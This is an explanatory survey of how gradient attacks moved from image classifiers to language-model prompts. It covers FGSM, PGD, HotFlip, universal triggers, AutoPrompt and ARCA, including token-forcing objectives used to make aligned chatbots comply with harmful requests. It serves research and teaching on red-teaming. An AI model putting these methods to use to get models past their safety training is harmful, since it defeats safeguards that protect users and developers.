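# How gradient-based attacks were carried from images to text prompts

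## Gradient attacks on images, and what changes with text

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes the output wrong or unwanted. To attack an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck", the attacker alters pixels until the classifier picks the wrong category. To attack a language model, the attacker alters the prompt until the model writes something its developers trained it to refuse. Developers also attack their own models, because good behaviour on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of good behaviour on adversarial ones.

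The standard attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. For every number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's error would change if that number rose slightly. Computing it requires access to the model's weights, and an attack with that access is called a white-box attack. The method suits images because a pixel's brightness can change very slightly. A language model reads tokens, which are units of text (usually a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can be swapped for another but not adjusted slightly. Since 2017, researchers have adapted the image attacks to work around this difference. Some of their methods use the gradient to guess which tokens to swap and then test the guesses. Others temporarily let the prompt become a blend of tokens and convert it back to text at the end.

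### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. A general-purpose optimizer found such a change for every image they tried, and people could hardly see the difference. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A fair share of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, an effect researchers now call transfer.

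A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimizer with a single step. Write L(x, y) for the loss, the measure of error that training pushes down, on an image x with correct label y. Close to x, the loss behaves almost like a straight line. If η is the change to the image and g is the gradient, each with one entry per pixel value, then

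L(x + η, y) ≈ L(x, y) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

Suppose that no pixel value may move by more than some limit ε. The sum is then largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack takes little computation. One forward pass through the network computes the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel.

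The images that stay within ε of x at every pixel value form an ℓ∞ norm ball, which is a box centred on x. Goodfellow and his co-authors justified a limit of this kind by the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel value discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not depend on such differences.

According to the 2014 paper, such small changes matter because there are so many of them. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step moves the output by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the output moves by about 96m. Changing one value alone would move it by about 0.03m. If all 3,072 values moved by the same amount in random directions, most of the effect would cancel, leaving about 1.7m if the weights were of equal size. On the handwritten digits,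 with ε = 0.25, FGSM made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. After training on such images, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%.

FGSM has held up better than the linear explanation of why it works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation on networks that divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each region. If the explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the networks were less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The gradient still gives a damaging direction, but the linear estimate may be inaccurate over the whole distance ε, so an attacker has reason to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each.

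### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. It takes a step of size α, smaller than ε, moves back to the nearest permitted image if the step has left the ball, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Π is the projection, which moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. (The method increases the loss, so strictly it is descent on the negated loss.) Projections can be hard to compute in general, but for the ℓ∞ ball the projection consists of two clips, which *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) writes out. One keeps each pixel value within the limit around its original, and the other keeps it within the valid range from 0 to 1. Each pixel is clipped independently of the others.

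A limit of 8/255 lets a pixel with a value of 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, range from 92 to 108. The step size in this example is 2/255. Attackers usually start from a random point within the limit, so this pixel might begin at 105.

- The gradient is positive, and the pixel moves to 107.
- The gradient is positive again. The step leads to 109, and the clip returns it to 108.
- Other pixels have moved in the meantime and the gradient here has turned negative, so the pixel goes down to 106.

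The other clip limits a brighter pixel with an original value of 252. The ball would allow it to reach 260, but the scale ends at 255.

PGD owes its standing largely to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote attack and defence as one problem, in which θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image and S for the set of permitted changes:

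min over θ of the average, over images, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training of a robust network. In theory, the inner problem looked intractable because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball and a gradient method climbs only the one near its starting point. Mądry and his co-authors tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single test images. The runs ended at peaks about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the peaks had nearly the same height, with no extreme outliers, so one run was about as good as another. The researchers conjecture that no attack restricted to gradients will find much higher peaks, which would make PGD a "universal" attack of its class, though they concede that isolated higher peaks may exist.

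This gave researchers a single tool for attack, evaluation and training. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on images altered by 7 PGD steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, the same numbers as in the pixel example above. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM and to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Networks trained only on FGSM images, at large limits, had no robustness to PGD, and testing them with FGSM alone could not have revealed this.

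By 2018 it was standard practice to test any new defence against many-step attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that had become useless to the attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Training against PGD survived, with 47% accuracy at a limit of 0.031. PGD is still in use. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, report that weighting the altered images as their own method does can improve training against PGD. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes PGD as the standard reference attack for the ℓ∞ ball and also lists AutoAttack, a set of four complementary attacks that needs no tuning.

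### From a prompt to a loss

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens and looks up each token's number in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the model can represent token number i as a one-hot vector, which has V entries, with a 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. A prompt of L tokens then becomes a table of L rows and V columns with a single 1 in each row. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation. The model also has a matrix with one row of real numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a one-hot vector by this matrix selects that token's row, which is called its embedding. All later steps are arithmetic on real numbers, ending with a probability for each possible next token.

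An image attack raises the loss on the correct label. A chatbot's reply has no correct label, so the attacker needs another objective. The usual choice is a target text t₁, t₂, …, t_T that the model should produce after the prompt x. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, minimize the negative log-probability of that text:

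L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_T | x, t₁, …, t_T₋₁)]

*Claudini* (2026), a study of attack programs written by AI agents, calls this the token-forcing loss. If the model gives the first token of a two-token target a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.1 given the first, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain to write the target. The attacker typically leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a suffix, a string of tokens that the attack can change. Zou and colleagues set the target to the opening words of a reply that agrees to the request, reasoning that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue.

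Fixing the target in advance lets the attacker avoid sampling. Ordinary generation samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The sampling step has no gradient because its output is discrete, like the prompt. With a fixed target, the attacker can feed in the prompt and target together and get every probability in the formula from one forward pass.

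The drawback is that the target is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. *FLRT* (2024) reports that models with strong safety training, such as Llama-2 and Phi-3, can often go back to refusing after a forced opening, so an attack may fail even when its loss is near zero. The loss also depends heavily on the target's wording. For one harmful request, Llama-3-8B gave the opening word "Here" a probability of 4 in a million and the word "Sure" a probability of 8 in 10¹⁵. These correspond to losses of about 12.4 and 32.5, so an attack that targets "Sure" has to reduce the loss much further, even though the word adds nothing to the attack.

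*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) returns to using sampled replies. Its method samples several replies, has a second model score how harmful each one is, and uses the scores to weight the gradients of the replies' log-probabilities. This way of estimating the gradient comes from reinforcement learning and doesn't require differentiating through the sampling step. Against a Llama 3 model with an added defence known as circuit breakers, changing the objective raised the attack success rate from 2% to 50%. This rate is the share of test cases in which the attack got the output it sought. A failed attack on a language model may therefore mean that the search over tokens failed, or that the search worked but optimized the wrong objective.

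### Where the gradient stops

On the input side, the gradient of the token-forcing loss can be computed all the way back to the embeddings. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) shows that an image-style attack works there. The attack adds a vector of free real numbers to the activations just after the embedding layer and adjusts it by gradient to make a random string of tokens the model's most likely continuation. An attacker who can only enter text can't use the result, because in general no text produces those activations. The gradient can be computed one operation further back, at the one-hot vectors, if the attacker treats their zeros and ones as real numbers. HotFlip, the earliest of the text methods, estimates the effect of a swap this way. The loss has no gradient with respect to the choice of token itself, because a token's number is only a label.

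Text is harder to attack than images because tokens have no natural order, rather than because there are so many possible prompts. The Falcon models that Geisler's group attacked in 2024 have a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, which allows some 10⁹⁶ different suffixes of 20 tokens. A 32-by-32 colour image with a perturbation limit of 8/255 has far more permitted versions, about 10³⁷⁸⁰, since each of its 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels. PGD can still attack such an image in 20 steps. Pixel values are discrete too, but their levels are ordered and close together, so an attacker can ignore the gaps and round at the end with little effect on the result. Rounding an arbitrary embedding to the nearest real token may move it a long way, and that token need not have a similar loss.

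The straight-line estimate is also less accurate for the same reason. A PGD step moves every pixel by 2/255, whereas a swap replaces one entire embedding with another. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, note that scoring a swap by gradient assumes a nearly linear loss and no change in the rest of the input. They think both assumptions probably fail in most cases, but the searches usually succeed anyway. So to learn the true effect of a swap, the attacker has to run the model on the new text. Geisler and colleagues (2024) put the typical number of model calls for a discrete attack at more than 100,000.

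Text is easier for the attacker in one respect. A limit of 8/255 exists so that the altered picture still shows the same thing. If the change turned a cat into a dog, a model that answered "dog" would be correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that attacks on a chatbot's safeguards have no comparable bound, because a harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt looked like. Any swapped token is plainly visible, but that usually does not matter. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) therefore define the permitted inputs in *TROPT*, a software library for such searches, by a maximum length or a restricted vocabulary, and do not require the text to resemble an original.

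The difficulty arises even with one position and three tokens. Let tokens a, b and c have the embeddings 0, 1 and 3, each a single number, and let the loss for an embedding e be (e − 1)². The loss formula has a value and a slope at every real number e, but a prompt can contain only a, b or c, whose losses are 1, 0 and 4.

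## HotFlip: choosing a character swap from one gradient

An attacker at token a in this example can compute the slope of the loss there but still has to choose between b and c. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, faced the same choice with whole words. They trained a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and then attacked it. Its dictionary held 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. For a given word in the review, the attack computes the gradient and keeps only the signs of its 128 entries, as FGSM does. It then finds the dictionary word whose difference from the current word best matches those signs, swaps it in, and moves on to other words until the label changes. The attack changed the label of all 2,000 training reviews, with an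 average of 9.18 swaps in reviews that averaged 71 words.

Signs give a direction but no size, so this method cannot estimate which of two swaps would do more damage. The published algorithm also has no rule for choosing which word to replace, and it ignores meaning. In the paper's example, the attack replaces the "I" at the start of a negative review with "Excellent", which makes the sentence ungrammatical.

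### A swap as a vector

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gave every possible swap a score. It attacked classifiers that read text character by character, so the vocabulary is an alphabet, and it called replacing one character with another a flip. In one-hot notation, a flip from a to b at some position changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1, so the change is a vector v with −1 at a, +1 at b, and 0 everywhere else, including all the other positions in the text.

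The straight-line estimate behind FGSM works for this vector too. Write J for the loss (L will stand for the length of the text). The estimated change in loss is the dot product of v with the gradient, and since v has only two entries that are not zero, almost everything drops out:

J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ v · ∇ₓJ = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

The superscripts mark the entries for b and a at the chosen position. One forward pass and one backward pass give these derivatives for every character at every position, and after that each score takes one subtraction. A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible flips. HotFlip scores all of them from a single gradient, whereas measuring their true effects would take 13,800 forward passes.

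FGSM computes its change directly from the gradient, and in text the result would almost never be a real character. HotFlip starts with the possible character swaps and uses the gradient only to rank them, so the result doesn't need to be rounded to a real character.

By the chain rule, the estimate also equals (e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑJ, where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two tokens. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this form to choose token swaps that make a model's output less useful for training a rival model.

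### When the jump is too long

The embedding version shows how the estimate fails. Suppose the attacker in the three-token example, with embeddings 0, 1 and 3, wants to lower the loss (e − 1)². (HotFlip raises the loss on the correct label, but the arithmetic is the same.) At token a, where e = 0, the slope is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2.

| Swap | Distance | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
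|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| a to c | 3 | −6 | +3 |

The estimate ranks c first, but switching to c raises the loss from 1 to 4, while b would have lowered it to 0. For this loss, a jump of distance d from a changes the loss by −2d + d², and the estimate leaves out the d², which is 1 for the jump to b and 9 for the jump to c. Unlike an image attacker, a text attacker cannot shrink the omitted term by taking a smaller step. Among tokens that lie in the same direction, the estimate also always ranks the farthest one first. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models mishandle, attributes the inaccuracy of such scores to the same cause.

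In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) flipped one character in every word of a set of German sentences and compared the estimated rise in a translation model's loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, and the true changes varied more than the estimates did. But the comparison is between whole sentences, and long sentences probably score higher on both measures, so the result is weak evidence of how well the estimates rank two flips in the same sentence.

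*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured how well the gradient ranks token swaps in passages written to fool a search system into returning them. The gradient ranked the best token first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than chance in a large vocabulary, but an attacker who takes the top-ranked token will usually miss the best swap. Later methods therefore run the model on a shortlist before choosing.

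### Insertions, deletions and several edits

HotFlip treats an insertion as a run of flips. To turn "cat" into "cart", it changes the third character from t to r and the blank after it to t. A deletion is also a run of flips, which shift the rest of the word to the left. The edit's score is the sum of the scores of its flips. The vector for an edit of N flips has 2N nonzero entries, each −1 or +1, so its length is √(2N). HotFlip divides the score by that length so that long edits don't score higher just because they contain more flips. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that such scaling made little difference.

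One edit is often too few. A greedy search makes the best-scoring edit, computes a new gradient on the edited text and repeats. Beam search keeps several partly edited texts going at once, so an edit that looks second best now can still win if it combines well with later ones. For three edits c₁, c₂ and c₃ in a row, the score is

score = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ the text after the first edit, and x₂ the text after the first two. Each term comes from a fresh gradient on real text, but the errors of all three estimates end up in the sum. The 2018 translation attack removes most of them. It runs the model on each edited text anyway to get the next gradient, so it uses the true loss up to that point and adds an estimate only for the next edit. This ranked the candidates better.

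With a beam of b texts and a budget of r edits, the search takes O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Checking every flip exactly at every stage would take O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the number of characters in the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For the 200-character text above, with a beam of 10 and a budget of 20 edits, the search takes about 200 passes in each direction, while exact checking would take 2.8 million forward passes.

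Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured the effect of a wider beam by attacking a classifier of toxic comments and counting the flips needed to change its label. Random flipping needed 56 flips on average, HotFlip with a beam of one needed 13.8, and HotFlip with a beam of ten needed 4.5. Nearly all of the gain from the wider beam came from the roughly 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities. On the other comments, the average fell only from 2.24 to 2.16. Using the gradient to discard weak flips and then running the model on the rest lowered the overall average to 3.2, but took almost three times as long as the beam of ten.

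### Misclassified news

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of news articles in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The attack could edit at most 10% of an article's characters, and it could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that might change the article's meaning. With a beam size of 10, it made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 0.9 confidence for more than 90% of the articles. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Around 80% of its edits were flips. Changing one letter in an article about the Soweto township changed the classifier's prediction from "world", at 57% confidence, to "science and technology", at 95%.

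The alterations hardly affected human readers. Crowd workers classified 600 articles, half of them altered, with a median accuracy of 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered ones.

The classifier was so fragile partly because it built its representation of each word from the letters. A model that looks up whole words would treat a misspelling as an unknown word. This classifier computed a representation for any string, so changing one letter could move a word's representation close to those of unrelated words. After one flip in "local", for example, the word with the nearest representation was "moral".

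An attacker may not always need the gradient. In the translation experiments where the aim was to do any damage, random edits were nearly as harmful as edits chosen with the gradient. Exchanging neighbouring letters at random even hurt German translation slightly more than exchanging letters the gradient picked. The gradient helped much more when Ebrahimi and colleagues set a specific goal, such as removing one chosen word from the translation. With the gradient, successful attacks of this kind on German translation changed 1.9 characters on average, compared with 6.5 without it, and the search needed about a quarter as many model calls. An attacker who wants a chatbot to begin its reply with a particular text also has a specific goal.

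### Training on real flips

Since HotFlip is cheap, its inventors could also use it during training, as Mądry's group did with PGD. The obvious alternative was to move the embeddings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, had done that because one-hot vectors allow no tiny changes. Their method shifts a text's embeddings by a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted it to characters and compared four ways of training the news classifier:

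| Added to the training data | Errors on unaltered articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Gradient-directed embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Real flips gave the most protection and the fewest errors on ordinary articles. The comparison is a little unfair to the embedding method, which Miyato and colleagues intended to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They said explicitly that it was not meant as a defence, since a shifted embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Researchers have since returned to embeddings to defend large language models, where searching for real tokens takes far more computation.

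Adversarial training was a weak defence, since the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. To save time, the training procedure took one gradient and made all of its top-ranked flips at once, up to 20% of the characters, while the attack at test time used beam search. Image classifiers trained only on FGSM failed against PGD for a similar reason. The later translation study reports better numbers, but against an easier attack, the same quick, one-gradient method used in training. When this attack made one chosen edit in every word, the German model scored 5.5 on BLEU, a measure of agreement with a reference translation. After training on such edits, it scored 26.5, with no loss on clean text. On words with their letters thoroughly scrambled, the trained model scored only 7.75.

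Training on real character edits also helped against ordinary typing errors. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 clean examples of a word-classification task and tested it on words with deleted letters. Accuracy was 60.7% after ordinary training, 60.8% after training with embedding noise, and 65.1% when part of each training batch consisted of real one-character edits chosen using the model's gradient. They attribute the difference to tokenization, since a missing letter can split a word into different tokens, whose embeddings lie far outside the small region that the noise covers.

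### From characters to words

That splitting also limits HotFlip, because its character version needs a model that reads characters. In a model that reads tokens, changing one letter may replace one token with three others, and no entry of the gradient corresponds to that edit. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, avoided this problem by not using the gradient. Their attack tries a test character at each position to find the sensitive places, then runs the model on every possible edit there. This exact checking is practical for short texts and a small alphabet. Against BERT, a widely used language model that reads tokens, the attack succeeded on 98.51% of AG's News articles with fewer than four edits on average.

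The gradient is still usable for swapping whole words or tokens, because the model has an embedding for each. But a word swap can easily change what a text means. If an attack replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review, the classifier is right to change its label from positive to negative. So when Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to a word-level sentiment classifier, they allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction). They also ruled out changes to common function words and swaps between forms of the same word.

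Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with the even more positive "terrific" in a scathing review fooled the classifier. The low yield makes sense because the rules leave few candidates for each word, and words with similar embeddings often have similar effects on the loss. The character attack avoided this problem because readers can understand misspellings that the model cannot.

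Later word-swap attacks had much higher reported success rates, in large part because their rules were looser. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. People rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' target of at least 4. When the researchers tightened one attack's similarity limits and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

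Whether an attack needs such rules depends on the attacker's goal. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and has to get it past a copyright detector. The streamer can crop the picture as obviously as they like, but it must still show the fight. Similarly, a review altered by a word swap to fool a sentiment classifier must still express its original opinion. At the other extreme in the paper's classification, the attacker may submit anything.

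A jailbreak, an input that gets a chatbot past its safeguards, is close to that extreme because, as Rando and colleagues explain, a harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt. An attacker can confine the swaps to a suffix, which may be gibberish, so every token in the vocabulary is a candidate, including the distant ones for which HotFlip's estimate is least reliable.

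## Universal triggers, AutoPrompt and ARCA: checking a shortlist of tokens

An attacker who may write any string can start from random or repeated words and replace all of them. The gradient gives poor estimates of the loss for tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, so between 2018 and 2023 several groups used it only to shortlist tokens for one position, then ran forward passes to measure the true loss of each.

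He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, asked whether any input, even one unlike a real message, would make a dialogue model trained on polite conversations insult its user. Their search moves through the input one word at a time. At each position, it uses the gradient at the one-hot vector to estimate how each possible replacement would change the loss. It then runs the model on the 100 words with the best estimates (1% of the vocabulary or less) and keeps a new word only if it lowers the loss. The search repeats its pass through the input until a full pass brings no improvement.

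To test the search, He and Glass used 500 ordinary replies that a model had already given, so an input for each target certainly existed. On a model trained on technical-support chats, the search found an input for 82.8% of them. They also tried letting the one-hot vectors take any real values and rounding them to real words at the end. This method succeeded for 63.4% of the targets before rounding and 0% after.

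The insults were harder to produce. When the technical-support models always wrote their most probable next word, the search found no input that led to an insult from the researchers' list. But for nearly half of the insults, it found a fairly natural input that made the insult at least as probable, word for word, as an average real reply, so a model that samples its words could occasionally produce one.

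### One trigger for many inputs

He and Glass searched for a new input for every target. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single short string, a universal adversarial trigger, that pushes a model towards a chosen output whatever text it is attached to. An attacker needs the model's gradients to find a trigger, but anyone can use it afterwards. The trigger t_adv should minimize

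the average, over inputs t, of L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t))

Here f is the model, ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and (t_adv; t) is the input with the trigger in front. For trigger position i, with current embedding eᵢ, the search gives each token in the vocabulary, with embedding e′, the score

(e′ − eᵢ) · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss averaged over a batch of inputs. The lowest score is best. This is HotFlip's estimate with an averaged gradient. A swap that helps on one review and hurts on the next scores near zero, so the top of the ranking goes to swaps that seem to help on most inputs.

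Wallace and colleagues then measured the loss on the batch for each of the top candidates, 20 for sentiment classifiers and 100 for a language model. They report that checking several candidates greatly improved the results. Beam search helped a lot against question-answering models but hardly at all against classifiers. They also tried a method modeled on PGD, which takes a small step in embedding space and then moves to the nearest real token, but it converged more slowly.

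A three-word trigger cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the researchers barred words that express sentiment. Accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) repeated the attack on newer models, where five tokens cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%.

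The most striking results came from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single word to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 89% to below 1% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. The same word cut the accuracy of a third model, which the search had not used, from 90.9% to 0.5%.

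This result reflects the training data more than the search. The word was a negative pronoun, and no other word in the dataset was more strongly associated with the label "contradiction". When Wallace and colleagues picked words by that association instead of by gradient, one model's accuracy still fell to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Models trained on the same data probably learn the same shortcut, which would explain the near-perfect transfer.

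Question answering gives better evidence that the search works. The attacker placed the trigger before a paragraph. The trigger contained an answer the attacker had chosen, surrounded by optimized words, and an attack counted as successful only if the model gave exactly that answer.

| Type of question | Chosen answer alone | Answer with statistically associated words | Optimized trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
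| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Transfer was also less complete here. The trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the original model, but 4.2% to 21.9% of the time on three other models. Optimizing it on two copies of the original model with different random starting weights raised that range to 7.3% to 33.5%, but lowered success on the original model to 34.4%.

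The last target was the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. A fluent model continues whatever the user wrote, so no trigger can force one fixed text after every input. Wallace and colleagues instead searched for a trigger that raised the probability of thirty racist statements, hoping the model would produce similar text. With a six-token trigger, 63 of 100 samples were explicitly racist, compared with 2 of 100 when the prompt was only the trigger's last word, the name of a racial group. The same trigger produced 58 racist samples from a version of GPT-2 three times as large. Both counts come from prompts that contained only the trigger. The paper gives examples of the trigger placed before a user's text but does not measure how often it works there.

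"Universal" here means that a trigger works across inputs, not necessarily across models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested later triggers, built to jailbreak chatbots, on 13 open models and found that transfer between models was inconsistent. However, most triggers optimized on models that had learned to refuse through ordinary fine-tuning carried over to new unsafe requests. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which looks for more natural triggers, notes that simple checks can detect the ungrammatical ones from 2019.

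### AutoPrompt: the same search for a different purpose

The search can also be used with harmless targets. In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used it to find out what language models had learned before being trained for a particular task. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in a text. To classify a film review, AutoPrompt adds a few free tokens and a blank after it, and counts certain words in the blank, such as "marvelous", as a positive verdict. The search chooses free tokens that make the correct verdict more probable across many reviews.

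For one position at a time, it forms the shortlist

V_cand = the k tokens w with the largest e_w · ∇ log p(y | x_prompt)

where e_w is the embedding of token w, y is the correct label, and the gradient is taken at the embedding of the current token. HotFlip's score would also subtract the current token's own product with the gradient, but that number is the same for every candidate and does not affect the ranking. AutoPrompt then runs the model on each of the k candidates, using a different batch of examples from the one that gave the gradient, and keeps the best.

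In the three-token example, the gradient at token a ranks c, which would raise the loss, above b, which would lower it to zero. With k = 2, both tokens are on the shortlist, and two forward passes show that b is better. The method would miss b with k = 1, because only c would be on the shortlist. In a real vocabulary, the shortlist is a tiny fraction of the tokens, so the method depends on the gradient ranking good swaps high, though they need not rank first. The measurements by Su, Nakov and Cardie suggest that it often does.

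RoBERTa classified 91.4% of a standard set of film reviews correctly with an AutoPrompt prompt, compared with 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand and 96.7% after fine-tuning on the task. On a test of factual knowledge, BERT's first guess was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt prompts, up from 34.1% with the best earlier method that used a single prompt per type of fact. Shin and colleagues argue that a prompt gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better prompt might always draw out more.

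An optimized prompt could score well by containing the answers, so Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and the answers in the training data from the fact prompts, and kept the test facts out of the training set. When one label was much more common than the others, the prompts often just made that label more likely. On two other language tasks, the prompts did little better than chance. Shin and colleagues also call the greedy search "sometimes brittle" and leave better searches to future work.

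### ARCA: better estimates for the shortlist

A shortlist is only as good as the ranking behind it. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, improved the ranking in two ways. Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), searches for a prompt x and an output o together. A developer might want to know, for example, whether any harmless prompt leads to a toxic reply, without specifying the reply in advance. ARCA maximizes

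φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where φ scores how well the pair fits the behaviour in question, and λ sets the weight of the requirement that the model would actually write o after x.

This creates a difficulty that earlier searches did not have. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects the tokens after it, and contains nothing about how probable the token itself is. For the last output token, the gradient of log p(o | x) is zero. ARCA avoids the problem by splitting the log-probability. If v is a candidate for output position i, then

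log p(o | x) = log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v)

A single forward pass gives the exact value of the first term for every token in the vocabulary, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Only the second term and φ need to be estimated from the gradient.

The other improvement concerns that estimate. HotFlip and its successors compute the gradient only at the current token. ARCA puts m random tokens at the position in turn, computes the gradient at each, and ranks every candidate v by

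e_v · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m) / m

All m gradients come from one batch. Jones and colleagues conjecture that their average is less noisy and approximates the loss better across the whole vocabulary.

In the three-token example, averaging the gradients improves the ranking but does not fully correct it. The slopes of the loss at a, b and c are −2, 0 and 4, which average to 2/3. With a positive slope, smaller embeddings have a lower estimated loss, so the ranking is now a, b, c, moving the misleading token c from first place to last. But b is still not first, and no straight-line estimate could put it there, because b lies between the other two and a sloping line is always lowest at one end. ARCA therefore still checks its top candidates with forward passes. Jones and colleagues used 32 gradients and 32 candidates per step.

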